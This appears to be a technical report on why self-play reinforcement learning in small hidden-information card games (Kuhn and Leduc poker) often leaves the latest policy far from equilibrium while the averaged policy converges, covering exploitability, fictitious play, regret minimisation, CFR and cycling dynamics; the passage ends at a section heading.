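# Deep reinforcement learning in small hidden-information games: why the latest policy often fails to reach equilibrium, and what that means for preference training of language models

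## Small hidden-information games and what it means to solve them

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a reward, and shifts toward the actions that earned more. Deep reinforcement learning does this with a neural network. In two-player games, the network usually trains by self-play, playing against copies or earlier versions of itself. Self-play has produced very strong programs for chess and Go, where both players see the whole board. It has had more trouble with games like poker, where players hide information from each other. In these games, a network can finish training with a strategy that a good opponent beats easily, even though the average of all the strategies it used during training is close to unbeatable.

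Much of the early evidence for this comes from two card games, Kuhn poker and Leduc poker. They are small enough that a computer can calculate exactly how far any strategy falls short of perfect play, which is impossible for the largest forms of real poker. In 2024 the Kuhn poker results also appeared in an argument about how to train language models on human preferences. Both the evidence and the argument depend on what "perfect play" means when cards are hidden, and what it means for a learning program to reach it.

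### The rules of Kuhn poker

In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), Harold Kuhn reduced poker to a game small enough that he could compute every optimal strategy for both players. The deck has three cards, which later writers call the Jack, the Queen and the King. Each player puts one chip into the pot (the ante) and draws one card, and the third card stays face down. The first player then either checks (passes without betting) or bets one more chip.

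- After a bet, the second player folds and gives up the pot, or calls by matching the bet. If they call, the higher card wins.
- After a check, the second player can check too, and then the higher card wins the antes. Or the second player bets, and the first player has to fold or call.

Every hand ends with one player winning one chip, or two if a bet was called. There are six possible deals and five possible betting sequences, so a hand can play out in thirty ways.

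### Games, policies and equilibrium

Kuhn poker is a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), which describes the software library used in much of this research, treats zero-sum games as a special case of constant-sum games, where the two payoffs always add up to the same number. Shifting everyone's payoff by a fixed amount doesn't change anyone's best move, so the same theory covers both.

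It is also an imperfect-information game, because a player has to act without knowing something relevant. The hidden information can be a card, but it can also be a choice the opponent makes at the same time. Lanctot and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors played in turns. The first player writes down a choice and lays the paper face down, then the second player does the same. The second player moves later but knows no more than if both had moved at once.

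An information state (many papers say "information set") is everything a player knows when making a decision. In Kuhn poker, "I hold the Queen and my opponent has bet" is one information state. It covers two possible situations, since the opponent may have the Jack or the King. Each player can hold any of three cards and face two kinds of decision with each, so there are six information states per player and twelve in all. A policy assigns a probability to each available action at each information state. It is deterministic if it always picks the same action at a given information state, and stochastic if it randomizes.

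A best response is a policy that earns as much as possible against a particular opponent policy. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing only their own policy. Nash (1951) introduced the idea in *Non-Cooperative Games* as a generalisation of the older solution for two-player zero-sum games. In reinforcement learning terms, each player's policy is optimal as long as the other player's stays fixed (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2022, *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*).

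Equilibrium is a sensible target in two-player zero-sum games because all equilibria give the first player the same expected payoff, called the value of the game, and a player who uses an equilibrium policy can expect at least their equilibrium payoff against any opponent. Hoehn, Southey and colleagues (2005), in *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker*, call this approach pessimistic, since it assumes a perfect opponent and wins less than it could against a weak one. They studied how quickly a player can learn to do better than equilibrium against a flawed opponent, whereas this report treats the guarantee itself as the goal.

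### The equilibria of Kuhn poker

Kuhn counted 27 deterministic policies for the first player and 64 for the second, then ruled out most of them with ordinary poker reasoning. Neither player should call a bet with the Jack or fold the King. The first player also loses nothing by checking the Queen, because a bet wins no more from an opponent with the Jack, who folds, and is called by an opponent with the King. For much the same reason, the second player gains nothing by betting the Queen after a check. That leaves five decisions open.

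| Decision | Symbol | Probability at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| First player bets the King straight away | $k$ | anything from 0 to 1 |
| First player bets the Jack, a bluff | $b$ | $k/3$ |
| First player checks the Queen, then calls a bet | $c$ | $(1+k)/3$ |
| Second player calls a bet with the Queen | $q$ | $1/3$ |
| Second player bets the Jack after a check, a bluff | $r$ | $1/3$ |

The value of the game is −1/18, meaning that with best play on both sides the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. Kuhn thought it plausible that this disadvantage comes from being forced to take the initiative.

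The second player has exactly one equilibrium policy, but the first player has a continuous range of them, from never bluffing with the Jack and always checking the King to bluffing with the Jack a third of the time and always betting the King. Two training runs can therefore end with Jack-bluffing rates of 0.05 and 0.30 and both be in equilibrium, as long as the other two probabilities in each run match its bluffing rate. Convergence for the first player means getting close to any policy in this range, so comparing a trained policy with one textbook solution can make a good result look bad.

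The first player has a whole line of equilibrium policies only in the standard game, where the bet equals the ante. Kuhn also solved the game for other ratios of bet to ante. If the bet is a little smaller or larger than the ante, the first player has only one optimal policy. Once the bet reaches twice the ante, the first player can stop mixing, and the value rises to zero.

### Why the Jack has no stable best move

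Take the first player holding the Jack. Checking loses one chip for certain: either the second player checks and wins the showdown, or the second player bets and the first player folds. The result of a bet depends on the hidden card, which is equally likely to be the King or the Queen. An opponent with the King always calls, and the bluff costs two chips. An opponent with the Queen calls with probability $q$, which also costs two chips, and otherwise folds, which wins one. The expected result of betting is

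$$\tfrac12(-2)+\tfrac12\bigl(-2q+(1-q)\bigr)=-\tfrac12-\tfrac{3q}{2}.$$

Subtract the −1 from checking, and the advantage of bluffing is

$$\tfrac12-\tfrac{3q}{2}.$$

This is positive when $q$ is below 1/3 and negative when $q$ is above it. If the second player calls 30% of the time, bluffing earns 0.05 chips more than checking, so the best response is to bluff with every Jack. At 40%, bluffing earns 0.1 chips less, so the best response is never to bluff. At $q = 1/3$, every bluffing rate earns the same, so no calling rate makes a bluffing rate such as one in five the uniquely best choice.

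The second player's decision works the same way. Calling with the Queen rather than folding gains three chips when the bettor has the Jack (winning two instead of losing one) and loses one extra chip when the bettor has the King. Calling is therefore better when $3b > k$ and worse when $3b < k$, so the second player is willing to call a third of the time only if the first player bluffs at exactly $k/3$. Each player has to hit a precise rate that makes no difference to their own winnings at that point, because the other player could exploit a different one.

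Repeating the calculation for the other cards gives the first player's expected winnings per hand, once the obviously bad moves are gone:

$$J=\tfrac16\Bigl(-r+b\,(1-3q)+c\,(3r-1)+k\,(q-r)\Bigr).$$

When $q = r = 1/3$, all three brackets are zero, so the first player's expected payoff is −1/18 for any $b$, $c$ and $k$. The first player therefore can't learn from results against a perfect second player how to set any of the three.

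The first player's best response changes abruptly when a bracket changes sign, because each of $b$, $c$ and $k$ should be 1 when its bracket is positive and 0 when it is negative. Two of the eight possible combinations are contradictory (for instance, one requires $q$ below 1/3, $r$ above 1/3 and $q$ greater than $r$). Hoehn and colleagues mapped the second player's policies into the remaining six regions, each with its own deterministic best response for the first player. The three lines separating the regions cross at the equilibrium point. Any small move away from that point lands in a region, or on a border between two, where some deterministic policy is a best response.

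### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

Since best responses jump about, researchers measure how much a best response would win. The standard number is exploitability. Write $J(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ for the first player's expected winnings when the players use policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define it as

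$$\mathrm{expl}(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\frac{\max_{\pi_1'}J(\pi_1',\pi_2)-\min_{\pi_2'}J(\pi_1,\pi_2')}{2}.$$

The first term is what a best-responding first player wins from $\pi_2$. The second is the worst that a best-responding second player can do to $\pi_1$. The result is the average winnings of a worst-case opponent who plays each seat half the time, and it is zero exactly when the pair is a Nash equilibrium. The formula doesn't contain the value of the game because, as *Approximate exploitability* (2020) shows, the values for the two seats cancel. Measuring a policy therefore takes two best-response calculations and no prior knowledge of the solution.

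Suppose both players use equilibrium policies, except that the second player never calls with the Queen ($q = 0$). The best response to this second player bluffs every Jack and checks every King, and by the formula for $J$ it earns 1/9 of a chip per hand. The first player's policy still guarantees −1/18, so the exploitability is (1/9 + 1/18)/2, or 1/12. By comparison, a pair of policies that chooses every action by a fair coin flip has an exploitability of 11/24, about 0.46. Exploitability changes smoothly as a policy changes, but the best response can change abruptly. A second player who calls with the Queen 30% of the time, close to the equilibrium rate, gives up only 1/60 of a chip per hand, even though the best response to that player still bluffs every Jack.

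The duality gap is the same quantity without the division by two. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2025) use it for games written as a single table of payoffs in *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games*. The poker literature often calls it NashConv, the sum of what both players could gain by switching to a best response. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021) defines exploitability as this sum divided by the number of players, while Ren, Sun and colleagues (2025) use the word for the undivided sum in *Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium*. Two papers can therefore report exploitability values that differ by a factor of two for the same policy. Exploitability here always means the halved version.

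### Leduc poker

Kuhn poker has no public cards and only one round of betting. *Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2005) introduced Leduc hold'em, which was designed to keep more of the strategy of Texas hold'em in a game of manageable size. The deck has six cards, a Jack, a Queen and a King in each of two suits. Both players ante one chip, draw one private card and bet. The dealer then turns up one public card, and a final round of betting follows. Raises are two chips in the first round and four in the second, with at most two bets or raises per round. At the showdown, a player whose card matches the public card wins. Otherwise the higher card wins, and equal cards split the pot (*Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, 2026).

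The public card changes the value of a hand halfway through the game. A Jack is the worst card in the first round but becomes the best possible hand if the public card is the other Jack. A player can therefore bet a weak card partly because it may improve, which is not possible in Kuhn poker.

*Minimizing Weighted Counterfactual Regret with Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2024) lists the sizes of both games, and *On-line Learning in Tree MDPs by Treating Policies as Bandit Arms* (2026) gives the range of payoffs. A history here is any sequence of deals and actions from the start of a hand, whether or not the hand is finished.

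| | Kuhn poker | Leduc poker |
|---|---|---|
| Cards in the deck | 3 | 6 |
| Information states, both players together | 12 | 936 |
| Histories | 58 | 9,457 |
| Histories that end the hand | 30 | 5,520 |
| Most chips a player can win or lose | 2 | 13 |

Published sizes for Leduc don't always agree. *On-line Learning in Tree MDPs by Treating Policies as Bandit Arms* counts 144 information states per player, or 288 in all, while most papers count 936. The difference is whether suits are counted. Each betting round has six points where a player must act, and five betting sequences lead from the first round to the second. Counting only ranks gives 3 × 6 first-round states and 3 × 3 × 5 × 6 second-round states, or 288 in total. Treating the two Jacks, two Queens and two Kings as six different cards gives 6 × 6 plus 6 × 5 × 5 × 6, or 936. Suits don't affect who wins, so the larger figure counts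 many equivalent states separately.

Researchers still use both games regularly. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) tests new algorithms on them and describes Leduc as small enough to compute an exact equilibrium. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em is far larger, with roughly $10^{160}$ decision points by the count in *Approximate exploitability*. Computing exact exploitability requires a pass through the entire game tree, so nobody can compute it for this game.

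### What a learning program does with such a game

A reinforcement learning program in these games typically starts with nearly random play and improves by playing hands and observing the results. Most of the methods use two quantities, the action value and the advantage. An action value is the reward a player can expect from taking a given action in a given information state and following the current policy afterwards. In a game with hidden cards, it is an average over everything the opponent might hold, weighted by how likely each holding is given the play so far. The expression −1/2 − 3q/2 from the Jack calculation is an action value. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the advantage of an action as its action value minus the average value of the current policy in the same state.

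Some methods learn action values and then choose the action with the highest value. This suits problems with a single decision-maker, where the environment doesn't change in response to what the agent learns and a deterministic policy is generally good enough. It works badly in rock-paper-scissors because, as Rudolph and colleagues point out, any deterministic policy there is as exploitable as a policy can be. They also note that some value-based algorithms cannot represent a mixed policy.

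A policy gradient method changes the action probabilities directly, moving them a small step in the direction that raises expected reward. It can easily represent mixed strategies. PPO and SAC are the two algorithms that come up most often in the discussion of toy poker. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a policy gradient method that discourages large changes to the policy in one update. SAC (soft actor-critic) learns action values and adds a reward for randomness.

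A method that can represent the right mixture may still fail to settle on it. The gradient of the first player's winnings with respect to the Jack-bluffing rate $b$ is $(1-3q)/6$, which is the difference between betting and checking multiplied by the one-in-three chance of drawing the Jack. This gradient doesn't depend on $b$, so it won't correct a first player who bluffs far too often while the second player calls too rarely. It lowers $b$ only after the second player has learned to call more, and it keeps lowering $b$ for as long as $q$ stays above 1/3, even if $b$ has already fallen below the right level.

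### Latest, best and average policy

Each training update $t$ produces a new pair of policies, $\pi_t$, which theorists call an iterate. There are three common senses in which the sequence of iterates can converge.

Last-iterate convergence means that the duality gap of the latest pair, $\mathrm{Gap}(\pi_T)$, goes to zero. Best-iterate convergence is weaker and means that the smallest gap seen so far, $\min_{t\le T}\mathrm{Gap}(\pi_t)$, goes to zero, so at least one pair in the run is good. Average-iterate convergence means that $\mathrm{Gap}(\bar\pi_T)$ goes to zero, where $\bar\pi_T$ is the average of all the policies up to $T$. The program may never have played this average pair during training.

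Kuhn poker shows how much the latest, average and best policies in a run can differ. Suppose the second player plays perfectly except with the Queen, and alternates between never calling ($q = 0$) and calling two times in three ($q = 2/3$). A best-responding opponent gains 1/6 of a chip per hand over the value of the game when $q = 0$, and 1/18 when $q = 2/3$. The latest policy is therefore always exploitable, but the average calling rate is exactly 1/3, which no opponent can exploit. If the rate drifted between the two extremes instead of jumping, it would also pass through 1/3 on every swing. The run would then contain an excellent best iterate, but the final policy would depend on when training stopped.

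The average policy that the theory requires draws one past policy at random at the start of each hand and follows it until the hand ends, as Rudolph and colleagues explain. This is different from averaging the probabilities at each information state separately. Suppose one past policy of the first player always bets with the Queen, and another always checks the Queen and then calls half the time. The first policy never reaches the decision whether to call, so its table entry for that decision should not affect the average calling rate. Correct averaging weights each past policy by how often its own choices lead to the information state. This weighting isn't needed in the alternating example, because the second player acts only once per hand.

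In a game with twelve information states, the extra bookkeeping is trivial, but with neural networks it gets awkward. Averaging two networks' weights gives a third network whose action probabilities are generally not the average of the other two's, because the probabilities don't depend linearly on the weights. Cai and colleagues give this as one of their reasons for wanting the iterates themselves to converge. One way around the problem is to store every past network and draw one at random for each hand. Another is to train an additional network to imitate the mixture. Xu and colleagues do this by saving strategies from the whole run in a buffer and fitting a separate average-strategy network to them at the end. Ren and colleagues list heavy computation and approximation error among the drawbacks of computing average strategies.

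Most people who train a network with PPO do neither of these things. They use the final network, so only last-iterate convergence guarantees anything about the policy they have. Best-iterate convergence would help if they could identify the good policy, but that requires measuring exploitability at many points in the run, which is easy in Kuhn poker and impossible in the largest games. A proof of one kind of convergence also does not necessarily carry over to another. Cai and colleagues studied optimistic multiplicative weights, a standard learning rule that raises the probability of actions that have had high payoffs and counts the most recent payoff twice. For games with two actions per player and an equilibrium that mixes both, they proved that the smallest duality gap reached within $T$ steps shrinks at least as fast as $T^{-1/6}$, with the same bound for all such games. Earlier work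 had shown that no such shared bound exists for the last iterate, because however long training runs, there is some game of this kind in which the latest policy is still far from equilibrium.

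## 1951–2019: Averages reach equilibrium while current policies circle it

Fictitious play, the first learning method for zero-sum games, already had the split between a good average policy and a poor latest one. George Brown proposed it in a 1949 report for the RAND Corporation and published it in 1951. Two players play the same game many times. Each counts the opponent's past actions, treats the frequencies as the opponent's policy, and plays a best response to them. Suppose an opponent at rock-paper-scissors has played rock 40 times, paper 35 times and scissors 25 times. Paper would have won 40 of those rounds and lost 25, a better record than rock or scissors, so the player chooses paper next.

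Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that the frequencies approach equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. The proof works by induction on the size of the payoff table. If every row and every column was a best response at some point during a stretch of play, the running totals can't have drifted apart by more than a multiple of the stretch's length, which is small next to a long history. If some row or column never was, the players were in effect playing a smaller game without it, for which the theorem already holds. The proof covers both players who choose simultaneously and players who take turns updating. Berger, in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, points out that the textbook version differs from Brown's in this order of updating.

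The theorem is about how often players choose each action over many rounds. In any one round, a player chooses a single action, which can't be an equilibrium policy in a game that requires mixing. In Kuhn poker, for example, a first player using fictitious play bluffs with every Jack while the second player's past rate of calling with the Queen is below 1/3, and stops bluffing with Jacks once that rate rises above 1/3.

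Convergence can also be extremely slow. Robinson's argument guarantees only that the duality gap shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$ after $t$ rounds, for a table with $m$ rows and $n$ columns. Kuhn poker has 27 rows and 64 columns, so the guaranteed rate is $t^{-1/89}$, and halving that bound takes about $6\times10^{26}$ times as many rounds. Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate is always $t^{-1/2}$ or better. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives a game with ten actions per player where the rate is only $t^{-1/3}$, even though the players face no ties between best responses after the first round. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) then proves that no fixed power of $t$ bounds the gap in every game. For every whole number $k\ge2$, it constructs a game with $(k+1)^2-5$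 actions per player where the gap shrinks as $t^{-1/k}$. At $k=8$, with 76 actions, halving the gap takes 256 times as many rounds.

They start with rock-paper-scissors, which shows why convergence is slow. In cycle $q$ of the example they analyse, both players play the three actions in turn, in runs of $3q+5$, $3q+6$ and $3q+7$ rounds. The runs lengthen because a longer history takes more rounds to outweigh. After $q$ cycles the players have played about $4.5q^2$ rounds, so a single run of about $3q$ rounds moves the frequencies by an amount proportional to $1/q$, or equivalently $1/\sqrt t$ after $t$ rounds. The players never stop switching between pure actions, and the average settles only because each run is a smaller fraction of the total rounds played.

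Even the average may not settle on one policy. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) studies games where one player's equilibria fill part of the policy space and each gives every action a positive probability. If that player starts with no prior beliefs, the average approaches the set of equilibria but keeps moving within it or along its edge. Exploitability still approaches zero, because every point in the set is an equilibrium. The theorem doesn't cover Kuhn poker, where the first player's equilibria form only a line.

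### Regret, and why averages work

Fictitious play does badly against an opponent who can predict it. Its next move follows from the counts, so an opponent who keeps the same counts can win every round of rock-paper-scissors. This failure shows up in the player's average regret, which is how much more they would have earned per hand by using the best single policy, chosen in hindsight, against everything the opponent did. Here the player loses a point every round, while some fixed action would at least have broken even, so average regret never falls below one point per round. A no-regret method drives average regret to zero (or below) no matter what the opponent does.

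When two no-regret learners meet in a zero-sum game, their average policies approach equilibrium. Write $\pi_1^t$ and $\pi_2^t$ for the policies in round $t$, and $J$ for the first player's expected winnings as before. The two average regrets after $T$ rounds are

$$R_1=\max_{\pi_1'}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T J(\pi_1',\pi_2^t)-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T J(\pi_1^t,\pi_2^t),$$

$$R_2=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T J(\pi_1^t,\pi_2^t)-\min_{\pi_2'}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T J(\pi_1^t,\pi_2').$$

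Add them. The winnings from actual play appear once with a plus and once with a minus, because one player's gain is the other's loss, and they cancel. Playing against a past opponent policy drawn at random for each hand is the same as playing against the average policy, so the first sum becomes $J(\pi_1',\bar\pi_2)$ and the last becomes $J(\bar\pi_1,\pi_2')$. This leaves

$$R_1+R_2=\max_{\pi_1'}J(\pi_1',\bar\pi_2)-\min_{\pi_2'}J(\bar\pi_1,\pi_2')=\mathrm{Gap}(\bar\pi_1,\bar\pi_2).$$

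The duality gap of the average pair equals the sum of the regrets, and its exploitability is their mean. If both regrets go to zero, so does the exploitability. The latest policies $\pi_1^T$ and $\pi_2^T$ are just one of the $T$ pairs in the average, and the identity holds even if they are terrible.

### Multiplicative weights and mirror descent

Multiplicative weights is a simple no-regret method. Let $v_t(a)$ be the expected payoff of action $a$ against the opponent's current policy, and let $\eta$ be a small positive step size. The update is

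$$\pi_{t+1}(a)=\frac{\pi_t(a)\,e^{\eta v_t(a)}}{\sum_{a'}\pi_t(a')\,e^{\eta v_t(a')}}.$$

If three actions start with probability 1/3 each and have payoffs of 1, 0 and −1, one update with step size $\eta = 0.1$ changes their probabilities to 0.367, 0.332 and 0.301. Repeating the update from a uniform start makes each action's probability proportional to $e^{\eta\times\text{(its total past payoff)}}$. Multiplicative weights is therefore a softened form of fictitious play, and with a very large $\eta$ it puts nearly all the probability on the action with the highest total past payoff.

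The same rule is a case of mirror descent, which picks the new policy by trading off payoff against distance $D$ from the current one:

$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\Bigl\{\eta\sum_a\pi(a)\,v_t(a)-D(\pi,\pi_t)\Bigr\}.$$

If $D$ is the KL divergence, the solution is multiplicative weights. If $D$ is half the squared distance, the solution is a gradient step followed by a move to the nearest valid set of probabilities. A closely related family, follow the regularized leader, maximises total past payoff minus a penalty on the policy. This family also includes multiplicative weights, which uses a penalty that favours randomness.

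Freund and Schapire used regret to show that the players' average strategies under multiplicative weights reach equilibrium. Cheung explains in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* that they tuned the step size $\eta$ to a planned number of rounds $T$. The general regret bound has the form $2\eta+C/(\eta T)$, where $C$ depends on the starting point. Choosing $\eta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt T$ makes the bound shrink as $1/\sqrt T$. With a fixed $\eta$, the bound levels off near $2\eta$ however long the players continue.

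### Counterfactual regret minimization

Regret methods for payoff tables don't transfer directly to poker, because the tables are too big. In Leduc poker, each player has 468 information states with at least two actions at each, which gives more than $10^{140}$ deterministic policies. In 2007, Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues got around this in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* by breaking a player's overall regret into one piece per information state. Their method is called counterfactual regret minimization, or CFR.

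For an information state $s$ and action $a$, the counterfactual regret is

$$R^T(s,a)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T w_t(s)\bigl(u_t(s,a)-u_t(s)\bigr).$$

Here $u_t(s,a)$ is the expected payoff of taking $a$ at $s$ and following the current policy afterwards, and $u_t(s)$ is the expected payoff of following the current policy from $s$ onward. The difference is the advantage of $a$. The weight $w_t(s)$ is the probability that the deal and the opponent's choices lead to $s$, leaving out the player's own choices. It is called "counterfactual" because it treats the player as if they had been trying to reach $s$.

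Zinkevich and colleagues proved that adding up the largest positive regret at each information state gives an upper bound on a player's overall regret. A program can therefore run a small, separate learner at each state. Their learners used regret matching, which plays each action in proportion to its positive accumulated regret, or plays uniformly at random if no action has positive regret.

In Kuhn poker, the policy can change abruptly in a single iteration. Suppose both players avoid the obviously bad moves and choose each action with probability 1/2 at the five remaining decisions. The second player then calls with the Queen half the time, so betting the Jack is worth 1/4 of a chip less than checking it. To get the regret for checking, multiply that difference by 1/2, because the first player already checks half the time, and by 1/3, the chance of being dealt the Jack. The regret is +1/24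 for checking and −1/24 for betting, so regret matching drops the rate of bluffing with the Jack from 1/2 to 0. The second player has been facing a first player who bluffs too much, so calling with the Queen has positive regret, and the calling rate jumps from 1/2 to 1.

The average policy still converges. Under the paper's bound, regret falls at least as fast as $\Delta\,|I|\sqrt{|A|}/\sqrt T$, where $\Delta$ is the range of payoffs, $|I|$ the number of the player's information states and $|A|$ the largest number of actions. For Kuhn poker this is $4\times6\times\sqrt2/\sqrt T$, or about $34/\sqrt T$, which guarantees an exploitability of at most 0.01 chips after roughly 11.5 million iterations.

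Progress can be much faster than the general bound guarantees. Zinkevich and colleagues simplified two-player limit Texas hold'em by grouping similar hands, which left about $1.65\times10^{12}$ game states and 57 million information states. The simplified game was still a hundred times larger than any poker game that earlier methods had solved. They ran two billion iterations in under 14 days on four processors, sampling the cards each time. Within the simplified game, the resulting average strategy lost 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand to a worst-case opponent. An opponent who distinguishes hands that the program groups together could win more.

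CFR returns the average policy because the regret argument applies to the average. Lee, Kroer and Luo (2021), in *Last-iterate Convergence in Extensive-Form Games*, showed that the latest policy of CFR with regret matching can fail to converge. They also cite a 2015 result by Bowling and colleagues, in which the last policy of CFR+, a faster variant, was better than its average policy in full two-player limit hold'em. The latest policy can therefore be good in some games even without a convergence guarantee.

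### Why the latest policy circles

The smallest example has two numbers and no cards. One player controls $x$ and wants to raise the product $xy$, and the other controls $y$ and wants to lower it. The equilibrium is $x=y=0$. If both take gradient steps of size $\eta$ at the same time, then

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t-\eta x_t.$$

Square both and add. The cross terms cancel, leaving

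$$x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=(1+\eta^2)(x_t^2+y_t^2).$$

Every step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by $1+\eta^2$. With $\eta=0.1$, the distance grows by a factor of $1.01^{50}$, or about 1.64, over 100 steps. Each step also turns the point about 5.7 degrees around the equilibrium, so in 100 steps it makes a bit more than one and a half turns.

Starting from $(1,0)$, the point after 100 steps is 1.64 away from equilibrium, but the average of the points is only 0.26 away. Summing the first update over all steps gives $x_T-x_0=\eta\sum y_t$, so the average of $y$ is $(x_T-x_0)/(\eta T)$, and the average of $x$ follows in the same way.

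Averaging stops working if the step size stays fixed for too long. After 1,000 steps at the same step size, the latest point is about 145 from equilibrium, and even the average is about 1.45 from it, further than where the players started. A step size of $1/\sqrt T$ prevents this, because the distance then grows by a factor of at most $\sqrt e$, about 1.65, over $T$ steps. Freund and Schapire's result requires the same tuning. Probabilities can't grow without limit as $x$ and $y$ do, but a fixed step size still leaves a fixed error in the guarantee.

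Kuhn poker contains this game. Hold the first player's King-betting rate at $k$ and the second player's Jack-bluffing rate at 1/3. The formula for the first player's winnings then reduces to

$$J=-\tfrac1{18}-\tfrac12\Bigl(b-\tfrac k3\Bigr)\Bigl(q-\tfrac13\Bigr).$$

Apart from the constant and the factor of −1/2, this is $xy$, where $x$ is the error in the Jack-bluffing rate and $y$ is the error in the Queen-calling rate. Two players who adjust only these rates by simultaneous gradient steps spiral away from equilibrium until one of the rates reaches 0 or 1.

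### Cycling, spiralling outward and chaos

Papers on this subject describe three kinds of bad behaviour that are easy to confuse. A cycling learner keeps returning to where it has been, while a spiralling learner moves further from equilibrium. In chaos, two runs that begin almost identically end up far apart. The theorems about each behaviour have different conditions.

In continuous time, the limit of ever smaller steps, the policies cycle. In the $xy$ game, the point stays at a constant distance from equilibrium and traces a circle. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved a general version for follow the regularized leader. If a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium in which both players use every action, then from almost every starting point the policies return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often.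 This holds even if the two players use different penalties.

Their proof has two parts. First, a player's payoff for each action doesn't depend on that player's own mix, which is why the Jack-bluffing rate was missing from its own gradient in Kuhn poker. As a result, a cloud of starting points keeps its volume as it moves, measured in differences between the actions' total payoffs, so it can't shrink to a point. Second, a certain quantity stays constant along each run, which keeps those differences bounded. For multiplicative weights, that quantity amounts to the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the current policies, summed over both players, so a run that starts with a positive divergence keeps it forever.

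Kuhn poker has no equilibrium that uses every policy, since the second player never folds a King. Mertikopoulos and colleagues showed that in such games, under a slightly stronger condition on the penalty, the learners stop playing the actions that no equilibrium uses but keep shifting among the rest. They converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and it is deterministic. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) extends the recurrence argument to sequential games. It uses a learner at each information state that weights action values by the probability that the opponent's play leads there, much as CFR does.

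In continuous time, average regret falls as $1/t$ against any opponent, so the average policies approach equilibrium quickly even while the current policies keep cycling.

Real programs take finite steps, which turn the circles into spirals. In *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey and Piliouras (2018) proved that when the game has an equilibrium that uses every action, multiplicative weights moves away from it in KL divergence, towards the boundary where some probability is zero. Cheung independently proved the same result for constant step sizes of at most 1/4 and any starting point that mixes all the actions and isn't already an equilibrium. Each step increases the divergence by an amount on the order of $\eta^2$ times the variance of the payoffs across a player's actions. This increase plays the same role as the $\eta^2$ in the $xy$ game, and a smaller step size slows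 the drift without stopping it. Bailey and Piliouras also covered step sizes that decrease, within limits, and other versions of follow the regularized leader. For versions whose probabilities can hit zero, they proved the weaker result that the policies get arbitrarily close to the boundary infinitely often.

Cheung showed that play can keep approaching the boundary and moving away again. If the only equilibrium uses every action and the step size is small enough, at least two of the action probabilities keep falling almost to zero and recovering, forever. In poker terms, a player would repeatedly almost stop bluffing and then take it up again.

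Those results assume that each player learns the exact expected payoff of every action. Reinforcement learning usually works from sampled hands, and sampling doesn't seem to help. In *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras, 2021), players draw actions at random and update on what each of their actions would have earned against the opponent's draw. With fixed learning rates, the policies diverged from equilibrium, and in the limit the players used pure strategies with probability 1.

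Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, also argued that multiplicative weights is chaotic. They followed a set of starting points and measured its volume in the space of the actions' total payoffs. The volume stays constant in continuous time, but in discrete time it grows exponentially, by a factor of at least $1+c\,\eta^2$ per step, where $c$ depends on the game and on how close the policies are to the boundary. A small difference between two starting points can therefore double within a number of steps proportional to $1/\eta^2$.

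The theorem applies only when at least one player has no dominant action, the step size is small (at most 1/512 with two actions per player, and possibly less), and every probability stays above some fixed level. The growth is in payoff totals, which can differ a lot while the policies look alike. The definition also includes the $xy$ spiral, where two runs that start 0.001 apart are 0.00164 apart after 100 steps. "Chaos" here means that a small error in the starting totals can eventually ruin a prediction of where a run will be at a given step, not that policies jump about at random.

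These theorems apply to particular update rules, which later work modified. Lee and colleagues proved that the last iterate does converge for optimistic versions of mirror descent, which use the latest payoff to predict the next one.

### What averaging costs with neural networks

On a small game, CFR needs one more table, the same size as its table of regrets, to compute the average strategy. In Kuhn poker that is 24 extra numbers, one for each action at each of the 12 information states. A neural network has no such table, so a program has to store its past networks or train another network to imitate their average.

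Saved copies of the network take up more storage as the run goes on. A network with a billion parameters takes up two gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a thousand copies take up two terabytes. The copies also have to stay available after training. *On the convergence of learning dynamics in games* (Grand-Clément, 2024) gives large language models as a case where computing averages takes too many resources.

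Training a second network to imitate the average avoids storing many copies, but the regret theorem covers only the true average, and any imitation error can add exploitability. As Lee and colleagues note, Brown and colleagues used this approach in 2019 in Deep CFR, a neural-network version of CFR. Neural fictitious self-play had already paired a best-responding network with an imitating one in 2016.

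## 2016–2020: Early deep reinforcement learning results in toy poker

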